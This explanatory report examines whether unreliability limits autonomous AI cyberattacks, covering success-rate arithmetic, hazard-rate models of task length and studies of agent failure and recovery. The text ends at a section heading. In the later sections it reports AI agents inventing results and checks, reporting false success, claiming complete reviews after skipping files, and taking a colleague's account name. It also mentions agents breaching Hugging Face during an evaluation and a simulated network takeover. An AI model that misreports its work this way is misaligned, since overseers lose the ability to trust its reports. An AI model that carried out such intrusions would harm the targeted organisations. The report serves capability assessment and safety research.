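# Reliability as the Bottleneck for Autonomous AI Cyberattacks

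## What does it mean to say that reliability is the bottleneck?

A cyberattack is a malicious attempt to get into a computer system, network or device, usually to steal or destroy something. Until recently, people made the decisions in these attacks and software did the repetitive parts. Developers have since connected AI models to the tools that security specialists use, and governments, companies and researchers now ask whether a model could carry out an attack alone, from finding a way in to reaching the final goal. A common answer is that current models have most of the skills but aren't dependable enough to finish, because a mistake along the way ends the attack early. On this view, the bottleneck for autonomous attacks is the models' unreliability rather than how difficult a task they can do.

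The systems in question are agents, which are AI models that use tools in a loop to pursue a goal over many actions. An agent issues a command, reads the result and picks the next command, until it reaches the goal, gives up or runs out of budget. In tests, this is often a token budget, a cap on the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model may read and write in one attempt. The software that gives the model its tools, memory and instructions is called a scaffold.

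An intrusion has several stages, which *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the "cyberattack chain". Attackers look for a target and a weakness in it, develop a way to exploit that weakness, break in, keep their access, and then carry out their goal. On all but the smallest networks, attackers usually have to repeat some of these stages, because the first machine they reach is seldom the one they want.

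Testers use two main kinds of exercise. A capture-the-flag challenge (CTF) is a self-contained hacking puzzle that the agent solves by finding a hidden string of text. A cyber range is a simulated computer network where an agent can safely attempt a whole attack. A range may include an active defender, a person or system that watches the network and responds to an attack in progress. A run on a range is an end-to-end success only if the agent reaches the final goal without human help. The real-world counterpart is an autonomous campaign, in which AI attacks one or more real targets and carries out the whole operation without human decisions.

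### Where the claim comes from

An international review of the risks of general-purpose AI, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio with contributions from more than 100 experts, states the claim plainly. Its chapter on cyberattacks says that autonomous attacks "remain limited because AI systems cannot reliably execute long ...". In the studies supporting this claim, agents issued irrelevant commands, lost track of the state of the operation, and failed to recover from simple errors without human help. The chapter adds that fully autonomous end-to-end attacks "have not been reported"; the nearest case was an intrusion, disclosed by Anthropic in November 2025, in which AI did 80 to 90% of the work and people made the critical decisions.

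Nobody has reported an attack, but the public record covers only attacks that somebody noticed, traced to an AI and disclosed. The claim that agents cannot reliably execute long sequences is an explanation for the lack of reports. It could be wrong even if the record is accurate, for instance if something else holds the agents back.

Both claims also rest on evidence published before December 2025, and some of the studies the review cites for unreliability go back to 2023. In June 2026 the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that assumptions about cyber risk can now become outdated "in months, not years", according to Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026). By September the UN Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*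 (2026) had described a breach of the AI company Hugging Face by agents that OpenAI was evaluating, so at least the claim about the record now needs qualifying.

Within a month, Ziegler (2026) objected to this explanation in *We Ran 1,060 Autonomous Attacks. Here's What the Industry Gets Wrong*, arguing that it holds for general-purpose AI but not for systems built for offence. Ziegler writes for XBOW, which has a commercial interest in the argument because it sells automated penetration testing (authorised attacks that look for weaknesses so that the owner can fix them). As evidence, Ziegler cites over 1,060 vulnerabilities that XBOW's agents have submitted and one exploit that ran to 48 steps. But Ziegler concedes that the agents work "in a scoped pentesting context, not unconstrained attack chains", so this evidence does not refute the claim about whole attacks. The post also omits the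 number of attempts, so readers cannot calculate a success rate.

### Peak capability and reliability

Peak capability is the hardest thing a model has done at least once in several tries. Reliability is how often the model succeeds when it repeats the same task or tries a similar one. A count of successes is evidence of peak capability, but measuring reliability also requires a count of attempts. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on two benchmarks and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. Their definition of reliability also covers robustness to changed conditions, the ability to recognise a likely failure, and limits on the damage when one happens. One of their measures, outcome consistency, gives the top score to an agent that fails every time. That suits an engineer who wants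 predictable machines, but the argument about cyberattacks depends on repeated success, which researchers measure in two simpler ways.

Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a test of customer-service agents, introduced pass^k because the older pass@k suits work where failed attempts can be discarded. For example, a programmer with a good automatic check can have a model write ten versions of a function and keep one that passes, but an airline can't let an agent rebook a passenger ten times and keep the best result.

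For a single task on which every attempt is independent and succeeds with probability p, the formulas are short:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

If an agent succeeds 30% of the time and its attempts are independent, the chance that it fails ten times in a row is 0.7^10, or 2.8%, so its chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries (pass@10) is about 97%. The chance that it succeeds all ten times is 0.3^10, or about 6 in a million. The same agent is therefore almost sure to work for someone who needs one success in ten tries, but useless to someone who needs ten out of ten.

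Testers don't know p in practice, so they estimate both measures from recorded runs. Suppose an agent succeeds in 3 runs out of 10. Those runs form 45 possible pairs, of which 24 contain at least one success and 3 contain two. The estimate of pass@2 is therefore 24/45, or 53%, and the estimate of pass^2 is 3/45, or 7%.

Published scores usually average over many tasks, which can hide how reliably an agent does each one. An overall success rate of 30% could mean that the agent has a 30% chance on every task. It could also mean that the agent always solves three tasks in ten and never solves the other seven, in which case repetition changes nothing and pass@10 and pass^10 are both 30%. Real results lie in between. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) gave models 507 business tasks, such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim, and ran each task 20 times.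 Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of single attempts and solved 47.5% of the tasks all 20 times. If it had a 66.5% chance on every task, it would have solved only about 0.03% of them all 20 times, so it must have been fully dependable on nearly half the tasks and much weaker on the rest. Qwen3.8-27B succeeded in 51.7% of single attempts. It solved 89.4% of the tasks at least once in 20 attempts, but only 10.9% all 20 times.

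Another common measure, the time horizon, combines reliability with task length. It is the length of task, in human working time, at which a model succeeds with a stated probability, such as 50% or 80%. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) attributes the 50% version to METR, a group that measures what AI systems can do. A model with a 50% horizon of four hours fails half of its attempts at four-hour tasks, so four hours is neither the longest task it can sometimes complete nor the longest it can complete reliably.

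### Two versions of the claim, and a rival

People who call reliability the bottleneck may mean one of two things. The first is that agents can do each step of an attack but rarely complete the whole sequence. No step is especially hard, but each stretch of work carries some chance of failure given that nothing has failed so far (the hazard rate), and a long attack has many stretches. The second is that agents do complete the whole sequence, but only on some runs, and nobody can predict which ones.

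The versions differ in degree, and a better model or an easier network could turn one into the other, but the difference still matters. An agent that completes an attack in 1% of runs has about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once in ten runs and a 63% chance in a hundred. An agent that succeeds in 30% of runs, as in the earlier example, will nearly always succeed at least once in ten. Both agents score close to zero on pass^10, which measures the chance that all ten runs succeed.

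On the missing-capability view, chance has little to do with failure, because some step is beyond the model and every run that needs that step ends there. Bengio and colleagues, who also blame unreliability, give evidence for this view. They write that some tasks call for abilities that AI systems lack, such as the precise numerical reasoning needed to break encryption. They also describe a system that placed in the top 3% of a CTF competition for high-school students but solved nothing in a professional one. Ziegler answers the encryption example by pointing out that most real attacks never need to break encryption. This is a fair reply, because a missing skill stops an attack only if every available route to the goal requires it.

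Whether the bottleneck is unreliability or a missing capability matters for forecasts. Unreliability could shrink through the kind of gradual gains that trend lines record. For example, the *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes the length of cyber tasks that models complete unassisted as doubling roughly every eight months, a figure since revised. A missing capability might persist for years or disappear as an obstacle with a single new model. The answer also determines whether a forecaster should extrapolate the best run out of many or the share of runs that succeed.

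### What evidence would tell them apart

The three positions predict different results from the same experiments.

| | Each step tested alone | The whole attack, run many times | Where failed runs stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken chain | The agent usually succeeds at every step | Very few end-to-end successes | At many different points |
| Hit-or-miss | The agent usually succeeds at every step | Successes and failures on the same network | At many different points |
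| Missing capability | The agent fails one step however often it tries | No end-to-end successes | At the same step each time |

If a substantial share of runs completed the attack, that would refute the broken-chain version and support the hit-or-miss version. The hit-or-miss version would be refuted if a long series of runs all failed. It would also be refuted if nearly every run succeeded, because reliability would no longer be the limit. For a given target, the missing-capability view is the easiest to refute, because one verified end-to-end success is enough. That view would still stand for harder targets, such as a network with an active defender.

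Proving that view is much harder. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) points out that zero observed successes do not imply that the true probability is zero. With few runs, the true probability can be well above zero. An agent with a 26% success rate will fail ten runs in a row about one time in twenty, and one with a 1% success rate will fail a hundred in a row more than a third of the time. A tester who stops after ten failures may report that an agent lacks a capability when it only has a low success rate.

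Testing steps separately biases the evidence toward the broken-chain version. Most evaluations examine isolated skills, as Bengio and colleagues note, and a tester who examines one stage alone gives the agent the right starting point and information. In a whole attack, the agent has to get there by itself, and its earlier mistakes can affect later stages. High scores on every stage therefore do not show that the agent could do every stage in context. The place where runs stop is often more informative. But if a step succeeds once in fifty attempts, the agent can do it in the sense of pass@k, yet most runs that reach it will fail there, much as they would if the step were impossible.

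More than one explanation can also apply to the same agent. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) separates the tasks an agent solves on every run from those it solves only on some runs. Tasks it never solves form a third group. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-stage analytical work, shows all three groups. On one set of 48 tasks, GLM-5.3-Flash succeeded at least once in three attempts on 54% and all three times on 31%, a gap that indicates unreliability. On another set of 18 tasks, it failed all 54 attempts. Hacking exercises have produced a similar mixture. In the CTF experiments of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), agents quickly solved easy and medium challenges but consistently failed those requiring long-range planning or complex analysis of unfamiliar software, which the study describes as a "distinct capability ceiling". The same agents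 tended to succeed on the first try or not at all, because they did not correct their errors.

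## How do errors compound over a long task?

The idea that long attacks fail because errors accumulate rests on simple arithmetic. Suppose a task has N steps, the agent must get all of them right, and it does each one correctly with probability p, however the other steps went. Its chance of completing the task is then

success = p^N

Even a low error rate can make a long task likely to fail. An agent that gets 99% of its steps right completes a 10-step task 90% of the time, but its chance of success falls to just below one half at 69 steps and to about 5% at 300.

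The formula also works backwards. An agent's success rate on a task of N steps implies a success rate per step of success^(1/N). AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, describes a 32-step attack to take over a simulated corporate network. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 runs, which implies a success rate of about 96.3% per step. AISI later reported that a newer version of the model completed it in 6 of 10 runs, which implies 98.4%. On this arithmetic, the success rate doubled because the error rate per step fell from 3.7% to 1.6%. A 90% success rate would require 99.7% per step.

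These figures are rough. After three successes in ten runs, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 65%, which puts the rate per step between 92% and 98.7%. Because an agent can retry a failed command, 96.3% is the chance that it eventually gets past a step, not that any one command works.

The steps were probably not equally risky either. If they had been, the average run would have completed about 18 of the 32 steps, but AISI reports an average of 22. The seven runs that did not finish must have averaged about 18 steps, compared with the 12 the formula predicts. Ten runs are too few to rule out chance, but harder steps late in the attack would produce this pattern. Some runs may also have stopped only because they used up their token budget, since AISI expected better results from a larger one.

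Solving for N instead gives the length of task that an agent can complete at a chosen success rate:

N = ln(success) / ln(p)

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) argues that tests of short tasks understate progress. It assumes that an agent has the same chance of success at every step and that a single error fails the task. Raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.5% looks like a small gain on a one-step test, but it doubles the length of task that the agent completes half the time, from 69 steps to 138. At 99.9%, the length is 693 steps.

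The formula assumes that accuracy stays constant during a task and that the agent never corrects a mistake. Sinha and colleagues tested the first assumption. They gave language models a list that paired words with numbers, then supplied one word per turn and asked for a running total. All but the smallest models got the first turn right almost every time. Yet even the best model, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its attempts. At a steady 99% accuracy per turn, the failure rate would not have passed half until turn 69. Accuracy per turn fell as the task went on, partly because models made more errors when they could see their earlier ones. Seeing earlier errors had little of this effect on models that reason in writing before they answer.

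### A constant hazard rate

Real work rarely divides into equal steps, so researchers often measure a task's length by how long it takes a person. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) used this measure for METR's time horizons. They assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software and machine learning, that take people between one second and 30 hours, and ran each AI agent about eight times on each task. The agents succeeded less often on tasks that take people longer.

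Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation for the shape of that decline. Perhaps the hazard rate is constant, so that an agent is as likely to fail in the next minute of work as in any earlier minute, just as a radioactive atom is equally likely to decay in any minute. (The minutes are those a person would need, not those the agent takes.) The chance of completing a task of length t is then

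S(t) = (1/2)^(t/h)

where h is the agent's half-life, which is the same thing as its 50% time horizon. Each further half-life of work halves the success rate. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

This is equivalent to p^N, but without having to decide what counts as a step. A 60-minute task is as likely to fail as a series of six 10-minute tasks or sixty one-minute tasks that must all succeed. Ord took the good fit as indirect evidence that long tasks are made up of subtasks, where failing any one fails the whole task, and that the agents of the time were poor at recovering from mistakes.

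The half-life also determines every other time horizon. The length of task that an agent completes with probability q is ln(q)/ln(0.5) times its half-life. The 80% horizon is therefore about 1/3 of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon about 1/7 and the 99% horizon about 1/70, and each additional nine of reliability shortens the horizon about tenfold. AISI estimates that its 32-step attack would take a person 20 hours. An agent that completes tasks of that length 30% of the time has a half-life of 11.5 hours, an 80% horizon of 3.7 hours and a 99% horizon of 10 minutes.

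Ord fitted the curve by eye and called the result suggestive. It matched METR's measurements about as well as METR's own more complicated curve. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, a ratio of 1/4 instead of the predicted 1/3. Ord attributed the difference to noise, but Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons across their models, not just in one.

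People departed from the curve much further. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. Twelve hours is eight times as long, so a constant hazard rate predicts a success rate of 0.4% (Ord's figure of 6.25% is an arithmetic error), but they succeeded more than 20% of the time. Ord suggested that people might be better at repairing earlier mistakes. Alternatively, the graph might combine people of different ability, in which case the weaker ones would fail first and the results on long tasks would mainly reflect the stronger ones.

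### Does the risk fall as a task goes on?

Hamilton (2026) reanalysed METR's data in January with a curve that allows the hazard rate to change. The Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying how long machines and patients survive, adds one parameter:

S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^κ)

The scale s sets the length of the tasks an agent can complete, and the shape κ sets how the risk of failure, or hazard rate, changes during a task. At κ = 1 the hazard rate is constant and the curve matches Ord's. Above 1 it rises, as it does for a machine part that wears out. Below 1 it falls, so the longer an agent has gone without failing, the less likely it is to fail in the next minute.

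Hamilton found κ below 1 for every AI model and for people. Leading models had values between about 0.6 and 0.9, and people had 0.37. More capable models had lower hazard rates overall, but κ showed no relation to model size. Hamilton concluded that people who understand a task well enough to get through the first few minutes rarely fail later, while AI models keep failing at a higher rate throughout.

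The value of κ has little effect on success rates for tasks near the 50% horizon but a large effect for much shorter or longer tasks. The table is calculated from the formula and compares agents with the same 50% horizon.

| κ | 80% horizon, as a share of the 50% horizon | 99% horizon, as a share of the 50% horizon | Success on tasks a tenth as long as the 50% horizon | Success on tasks ten times as long |
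|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (constant hazard) | 1/3 | 1/70 | 93% | 0.1% |
| 0.9 | 1/3.5 | 1/110 | 92% | 0.4% |
| 0.6 | 1/7 | 1/1,200 | 84% | 6% |
| 0.37 (people) | 1/21 | 1/93,000 | 74% | 20% |

A lower κ therefore helps on very long tasks and hurts on short ones. The extreme figure for people calls for caution. Kwa and colleagues recorded 13 failures in 249 human attempts at tasks that take at most 30 seconds. METR (2026), in a note by one of the study's main authors, says that human testers often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task. A few such failures on very easy tasks are enough to reduce a 99% horizon to almost zero.

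The results changed Ord's mind, and in February he wrote in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that AI agents "probably don't have a constant hazard rate", because κ was significantly below 1 for every model. The half-life would then understate success on tasks longer than the 50% horizon and overstate it on shorter ones. Ord was still puzzled that Claude Opus 4.5 had a long 50% horizon but an unremarkable 80% horizon. A low, human-like κ would explain this, but the model's estimated κ was similar to that of other models.

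Ord also warned that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain", because the data do not favour one curve over its rivals. METR's own fit uses a log-logistic curve,

S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where h is again the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls. In Hamilton's comparison, the Weibull curve fitted better for seven AI models and the log-logistic curve for the other seven. The two curves nearly coincide in the middle, where most of the informative data lie, but Ord notes that the Weibull curve puts the 99% horizon at a twentieth of the length that the log-logistic curve gives. Even within the Weibull family the range is wide. The agent that completes 20-hour tasks 30% of the time has a 99% horizon of 10 minutes if κ is 1, but only 25 seconds if κ is 0.6.

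More data of the same kind won't settle this soon. METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task length, with far fewer than 1% broken or wrongly scored. If 2% were broken, a perfect agent would score 98% and its 99% horizon would be measured as zero. Hamilton calculates that at failure rates near 0.01%, telling the curves apart would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks. Even the 80% horizons are less reliable than they look, because METR derives them from a two-parameter curve. Better results on hard tasks can flatten that curve and lower an agent's 80% horizon.

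### Easy and hard tasks in the same curve

The way success rates fall across tasks of increasing length may not describe what happens within any one task. Imagine that half the tasks of every length are easy for an agent, with a half-life of ten hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of one hour. Within each task the hazard rate is constant, so no task becomes safer as the agent works through it. The overall success rate is 72% on one-hour tasks, 56% on two-hour tasks, 31% on seven-hour tasks and 29% on eight-hour tasks. If these rates are treated as the record of a single process, the chance of failing in the next hour appears to fall from 28% at the start to 7% after seven hours. It appears to fall because the agent fails almost all the long hard tasks, so nearly all its successes on long tasks come from the easy ones.

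In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) turned this into a general objection to Hamilton's and Ord's conclusion. Zhao distinguishes κ, the shape of the curve across tasks, from k, the shape of the risk within a task. If tasks vary in difficulty, any k equal to or greater than κ can produce exactly the same curve. A fitted κ of 0.6 is therefore compatible with a hazard rate that falls during a task (k = 0.6), stays constant (k = 1) or rises (k = 2). When Zhao simulated tasks with a constant hazard rate and enough variation in difficulty, a Weibull fit gave κ = 0.53.

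The same holds for METR's log-logistic curve, where k can be any value from β upwards. If a published 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon or less, β is at most 1, and the curve does not rule out a constant or rising hazard rate. The horizons that Kwa and colleagues measured meet this condition, since their 80% horizons are four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons.

Some tasks may be easier per minute than others, and averaging over them would make the hazard rate appear to fall. Ord described this effect in a footnote to the 2025 paper, and statisticians have known about it for decades from studies of human mortality. Hamilton also warned that METR's data barely separate task length from difficulty. Variation in difficulty would push κ down for all models at once, so a κ below 1 for every model is weaker evidence than it seemed to Ord in February. This variation could also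 account for some of the difference between people and AI models, if people vary more in which tasks they find hard.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated how hard each of 228 METR tasks was for 26 AI models. Average difficulty rose overall with the time a person needs for the task, but it was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. A single hazard rate per minute cannot produce that plateau. Tasks of the same length also vary a great deal in difficulty, which affects reliability. Moss (2026), in *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet has an 80% horizon of 21 minutes on tasks of typical difficulty for their length, but under one minute on tasks picked at random, because the hardest tasks lower the average success rate by more than the easiest ones raise it.

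METR's published figure for that model was 15 minutes. METR's Thomas Kwa replied to Moss that its method already pools all tasks of a given length, so its result should be close to the random-task figure. A statistician who works with METR reported that a similar analysis had produced 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for recent leading models. One likely reason for the disagreement is that the human completion times for some tasks are estimated rather than measured, and errors in those estimates look like variation in difficulty. The size of the effect remains in dispute.

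### What repeated runs add

Running an agent on the same task more than once helps to separate the two explanations, because both runs face the same difficulty. Give each task its own difficulty Z, so that an agent completes it with probability

exp(−Z(t/s)^k)

If the runs are independent, the chance that two of them both succeed is this probability squared, exp(−2Z(t/s)^k). That equals the chance of succeeding once on a task 2^(1/k) times as long. The result holds however difficulty varies between tasks, as long as the mixture of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length.

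With a constant hazard rate, two successes on one-hour tasks should therefore be as common as one success on two-hour tasks. In the earlier example, the agent completes the easy one-hour tasks 93.3% of the time and the hard ones 50% of the time, so two runs both succeed on 56% of tasks, which is also its success rate on two-hour tasks. If risk falls during a task, with k = 0.6, two successes should be as common as one success on a task 3.2 times as long. If risk rises, with k = 2, the equivalent task is only 1.4 times as long. Testers can estimate k by comparing an agent's pass^2 curve with its ordinary success curve.

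Zhao applied this method to METR's published runs and found no sign that risk falls during a task. For most leading models, the estimated risk rose. A more cautious version of the analysis compared only runs launched at different times, in case a shared technical fault had affected a whole batch. In that version, risk rose significantly for all five leading models in METR's older data and for three of the five that could be tested in the newer data. The result was fragile, however, because none of the ten leading models showed a significant rise when Zhao restricted the newer data to tasks that people had completed while being timed.

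A more fundamental problem is that this reading of k depends on what Zhao calls the prefix assumption, that the first hour of a two-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task. METR's data record only whether the agent finished, so they can seldom show whether this is true. Suppose an agent completes 80% of one-hour tasks and 50% of two-hour tasks. It may get through the first hour of the two-hour tasks 80% of the time and then fail more often in the second hour. Or the two-hour tasks may be harder from the start, so that it gets through the first hour only 71% of the time and the second hour is no riskier than the first. Both explanations fit the same completion rates. Zhao proves more generally that if records of final outcomes are compatible with the prefix assumption, no statistical method can use them to detect that it is false.

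### The same steps in a longer task

Zhao tested the assumption with a task in which a computer can check every step. The model receives a starting number and two lists. At each step it multiplies the current number by the next entry in one list and adds the next entry in the other. A 24-step problem is the first half of a 48-step problem, so the first 24 steps should be equally hard in both. In each of four experiments, Zhao generated 100 new problems and ran each one eight times at each length.

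The first experiment used Qwen3-8B, a small open model. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when they were the whole task, but in only 573 of 800 when another 24 steps followed, a drop of 15.5 percentage points. The drop was 14.0 points in a repeat, or 12.8 with the settings the model's developers recommend, and 9.5 points in a third experiment. In the fourth, which used OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, the model's success rate on the first 48 steps fell by 31.5 points when the task had 96 steps instead of 48.

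The prefix assumption therefore failed every time. Among runs that were correct through step 18, Qwen3-8B with the recommended settings failed on steps 19 to 24 in 1.8% of runs when the task ended at step 24, and in 13.4% when it continued to step 48. Most of the effect on this model came from the longer lists in the prompt, although they added only 144 tokens. The lists accounted for about half of the effect on gpt-oss-20b.

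The experiments also provide a check, without the prefix assumption, on how risk changes within a single run. If the second half of a 48-step problem were no riskier than the first, the chance of getting all 48 steps right would be at least the square of the chance of getting the first 24 right. In the first experiment, it was about 50 percentage points below that square on average. Risk must therefore have risen during at least some of the problems. This is the opposite of what κ below 1 had seemed to show, and it agrees with the falling accuracy that Sinha and colleagues measured.

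But long arithmetic is a poor stand-in for a cyberattack. These models had no tools and no outside signal that they had made a mistake, whereas a hacking agent can often see that a command has failed and try another. The results show that a longer task can make the same early steps harder, but they don't establish that this happens in cyberattacks. Testers could check by building two simulated networks that begin with identical steps, one much larger than the other, and recording whether each run is still on course at a fixed checkpoint. If the effect also occurs in attacks, it is another reason why tests of single stages overstate what an agent can do in a whole attack.

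### Bad luck or inability?

Running an agent several times on each task can help show whether it fails by chance or because it can't do the task, which an average success rate cannot show. Results on the same task will match far more often if the agent always completes some tasks and never completes others than if it fails by chance.

Nguyen and Fithian examined every set of repeated runs in METR's data, where one AI model attempted the same task several times, and found that all the runs had the same result in 83% of sets. They calculated that this would happen in about 60% of sets if runs were independent and the chance of success depended only on the model and the task's length. Even that baseline is high because the data include old models on long tasks, which are likely to fail, and new models on very short tasks, which are likely to succeed. The model, task length and chance do not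 explain the remaining gap of about 23 percentage points.

Another result in Zhao's review of related work supports this. Alfredo Merlet Echavarría measured the task length at which an agent has a 50% chance of succeeding four times out of four, and found it to be about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon. If all tasks of the same length were equally hard for an agent, the κ values that Hamilton found would make it about 5 to 10 times shorter. The measured reduction is much smaller because a model that completes a task once will usually complete it again.

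The natural explanation is that many failures in METR's data came from tasks the agent could do rarely or not at all, rather than from bad luck. That would be evidence against the broken-chain view, in which every long task is a series of similar gambles, and evidence that missing capabilities cause many failures. It would also mean that the half-life describes an agent's record over many tasks but not its chances on any particular one.

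This evidence is limited because the 83% includes unanimous successes as well as unanimous failures, and failing a few runs does not prove that a model cannot do a task. Runs could also agree for reasons unrelated to difficulty, such as a fault in the test equipment that affects a whole batch. Zhao checked for this by comparing runs launched together with runs launched at different times, and found no sign of it in the pooled data from all models. However, the check would usually have missed a modest effect.

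METR's tasks are also mostly ordinary software work. In a simulated attack, a model can fail at a task it is able to do. The same version of Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on AISI's 32-step network in three attempts and failed in seven. Since it could do the task, the seven failures came from something that varied between runs.

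## Why do agents fail on long tasks, and how often do they recover?

Researchers can't tell from success rates why results vary between runs, so they read the full record of each run, mark the step where it went wrong and look at what the agent did next. Most of these records come from programming, computer administration and research questions rather than from attacks. In all of these tasks, as in attacks, the agent issues a command, reads the result and chooses the next command, so the records are a reasonable guide to what can go wrong in any long task.

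### Early mistakes that surface late

*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,794 runs on 89 tasks from Terminal-Bench, which agents carry out by typing commands. Seven models from 2025 were used, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, and 1,184 of the runs failed. An AI model drafted the labels for each failed run, and two people checked them. By step 7, the agent had made the decisive error in half of the failed runs, although the median failed run lasted 27 steps. The first visible sign of trouble typically came around step 16.

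In one run, the agent tried to move into a project folder at step 2. The command failed without printing an error, and the agent began building a website in the wrong folder. Nothing revealed the mistake until step 23, when another command reported that the folder did not belong to a project.

In November, *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reported a similar pattern in 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems, mostly on research questions. The fault that led to failure occurred at a median of 18% of the way through the run. In 71 runs it first affected the agents' plans, notes or beliefs about the task, rather than a tool or an outside system. In 10 runs the error came before work began, because the managing agent passed on a garbled version of the task. An AI model did all the labelling, and no human checked its consistency. However, 88 of the runs already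 had human labels for the decisive step, and the AI's label was within one step of the human label in 59% of those runs.

Some failures start later in a run. *Capable but Unreliable* (Lee, 2026) compared successful and failed runs of the same model on the same task, measuring how closely each run followed the tool calls that successful runs share. The two groups followed these calls about equally closely in the first half of the run and differed only in the second. An early error could still be the cause of some of these failures, since an agent with a false belief may keep making the usual tool calls for some time. The comparison also leaves out tasks that a model always fails, where an early error may just mean that the task is too hard.

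### What goes wrong

Agents can fail because they are unreliable or because they lack the necessary capabilities. Zhao and colleagues attributed 58% of decisive errors to misuse of information that the agent already had or could easily have checked, 33% to missing knowledge or skill, and the remaining 9% mostly to outside obstacles. This suggests that missing capabilities explain about a third of failures. The true share could be larger, because an agent that makes the same false assumption on every run will fail as consistently as one that lacks the skill.

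False assumptions were the most common type of failure, at 31%. Agents also made up facts, results or checks, and this was the original fault in 26% of the runs that Wang and colleagues examined. In one case, an agent responsible for checking the work noted that some gyms' distances were "simulated" but still reported those gyms as verified. Other agents usually accepted an invented fact and passed it on within a few turns.

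Agents also lose track of instructions and earlier work. Ignoring or forgetting a stated requirement caused 15% of the decisive errors on Terminal-Bench, and agents repeated steps they had already taken in 33 of the 95 multi-agent runs. Wang and colleagues cite a simulated vending business in which every model had some runs that collapsed after forgotten orders, misread delivery schedules or endless loops. The collapses did not coincide with the context window (the amount of text a model can process at once) filling up, so lack of space is not the only reason agents lose track.

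Some agents stop too soon, as in 22 of the 95 runs, and others fail to stop. In a simulated software company, one agent had to ask a colleague where to find some code. It changed its own account name to the colleague's, sent the question to someone else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was still waiting for a reply.

Finally, agents report success they have not achieved. Zhao and colleagues found false evidence of success in 26% of failed runs. In 84% of these cases, it appeared only after the agent had gone off course for good, so it was usually a response to failure rather than the cause. Agents may also misreport their own checking. Wang and colleagues cite research in which coding agents skipped files they were supposed to review in 68% of runs. In 80% of those runs, the agents claimed a complete review or did not mention the skipped files.

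Some recorded failures have causes outside the agent. Wang and colleagues drew part of their sample from a set of 58 failed runs, 26 of which ended when the model provider's content filter blocked a request. In 25 of those 26, the scaffold then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. Counting these runs as reasoning errors would overstate how often the model went wrong.

### How often do agents recover?

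On Terminal-Bench, agents overcame at least one error in 71% of successful runs, or about 433 runs. Another 1,184 runs failed, so agents still succeeded in roughly 27% of the runs that went wrong at some point.

*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar figure from 2,518 runs in software engineering, terminal work and biology. Annotators marked the first step that took each run off any path to a solution. Agents still solved the task in 30.5% of runs with such a mistake, and in 38.5% they never acknowledged the mistake in their written reasoning. When nothing was visibly broken, they caught the mistake in only about one run in seven. These figures exclude about 43% of the failed runs, in which problems built up gradually and no single mistake was decisive.

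Agents recovered from 72% of first mistakes in software engineering but only 19% in terminal work. Yet the software agents were worse at noticing their mistakes, missing 76% of them. Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference in recovery to feedback. Programming agents can use tests to detect errors and confirm repairs, whereas the terminal tasks gave less help of this kind. This is plausible, but the two sets of tasks also came from different sources and were run with different mixes of models, so feedback may not be the whole explanation.

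In failed runs, agents often leave visible errors unaddressed or misidentify their cause. Successful and failed runs on Terminal-Bench received visible error signals about equally often (74% and 72%), but agents responded to at least one signal in 92% of the successful runs and only 37% of the failed ones. In 24% of failed runs, the agent spent most of its remaining steps repairing the wrong problem.

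In 68 of the 95 failed multi-agent runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, but agents acted on that evidence in only 7 of those. When they did change course, they typically chose a new action but kept the belief that had caused the problem. No response fully removed the error, but this is weak evidence of how often repair works in general. The sample contains only failures, and a run that fully repaired its error would probably have succeeded and been left out.

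Outside observers also have trouble spotting an agent's mistakes and failures. When Rahman and colleagues asked six leading models to find the first mistake in a finished run, the best model succeeded in fewer than a third of cases. A monitoring model that read Terminal-Bench runs step by step to catch failures as they happened was usually right when it declared a run lost, but it recognised at most 29% of the lost runs.

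### Why repair matters more as tasks get longer

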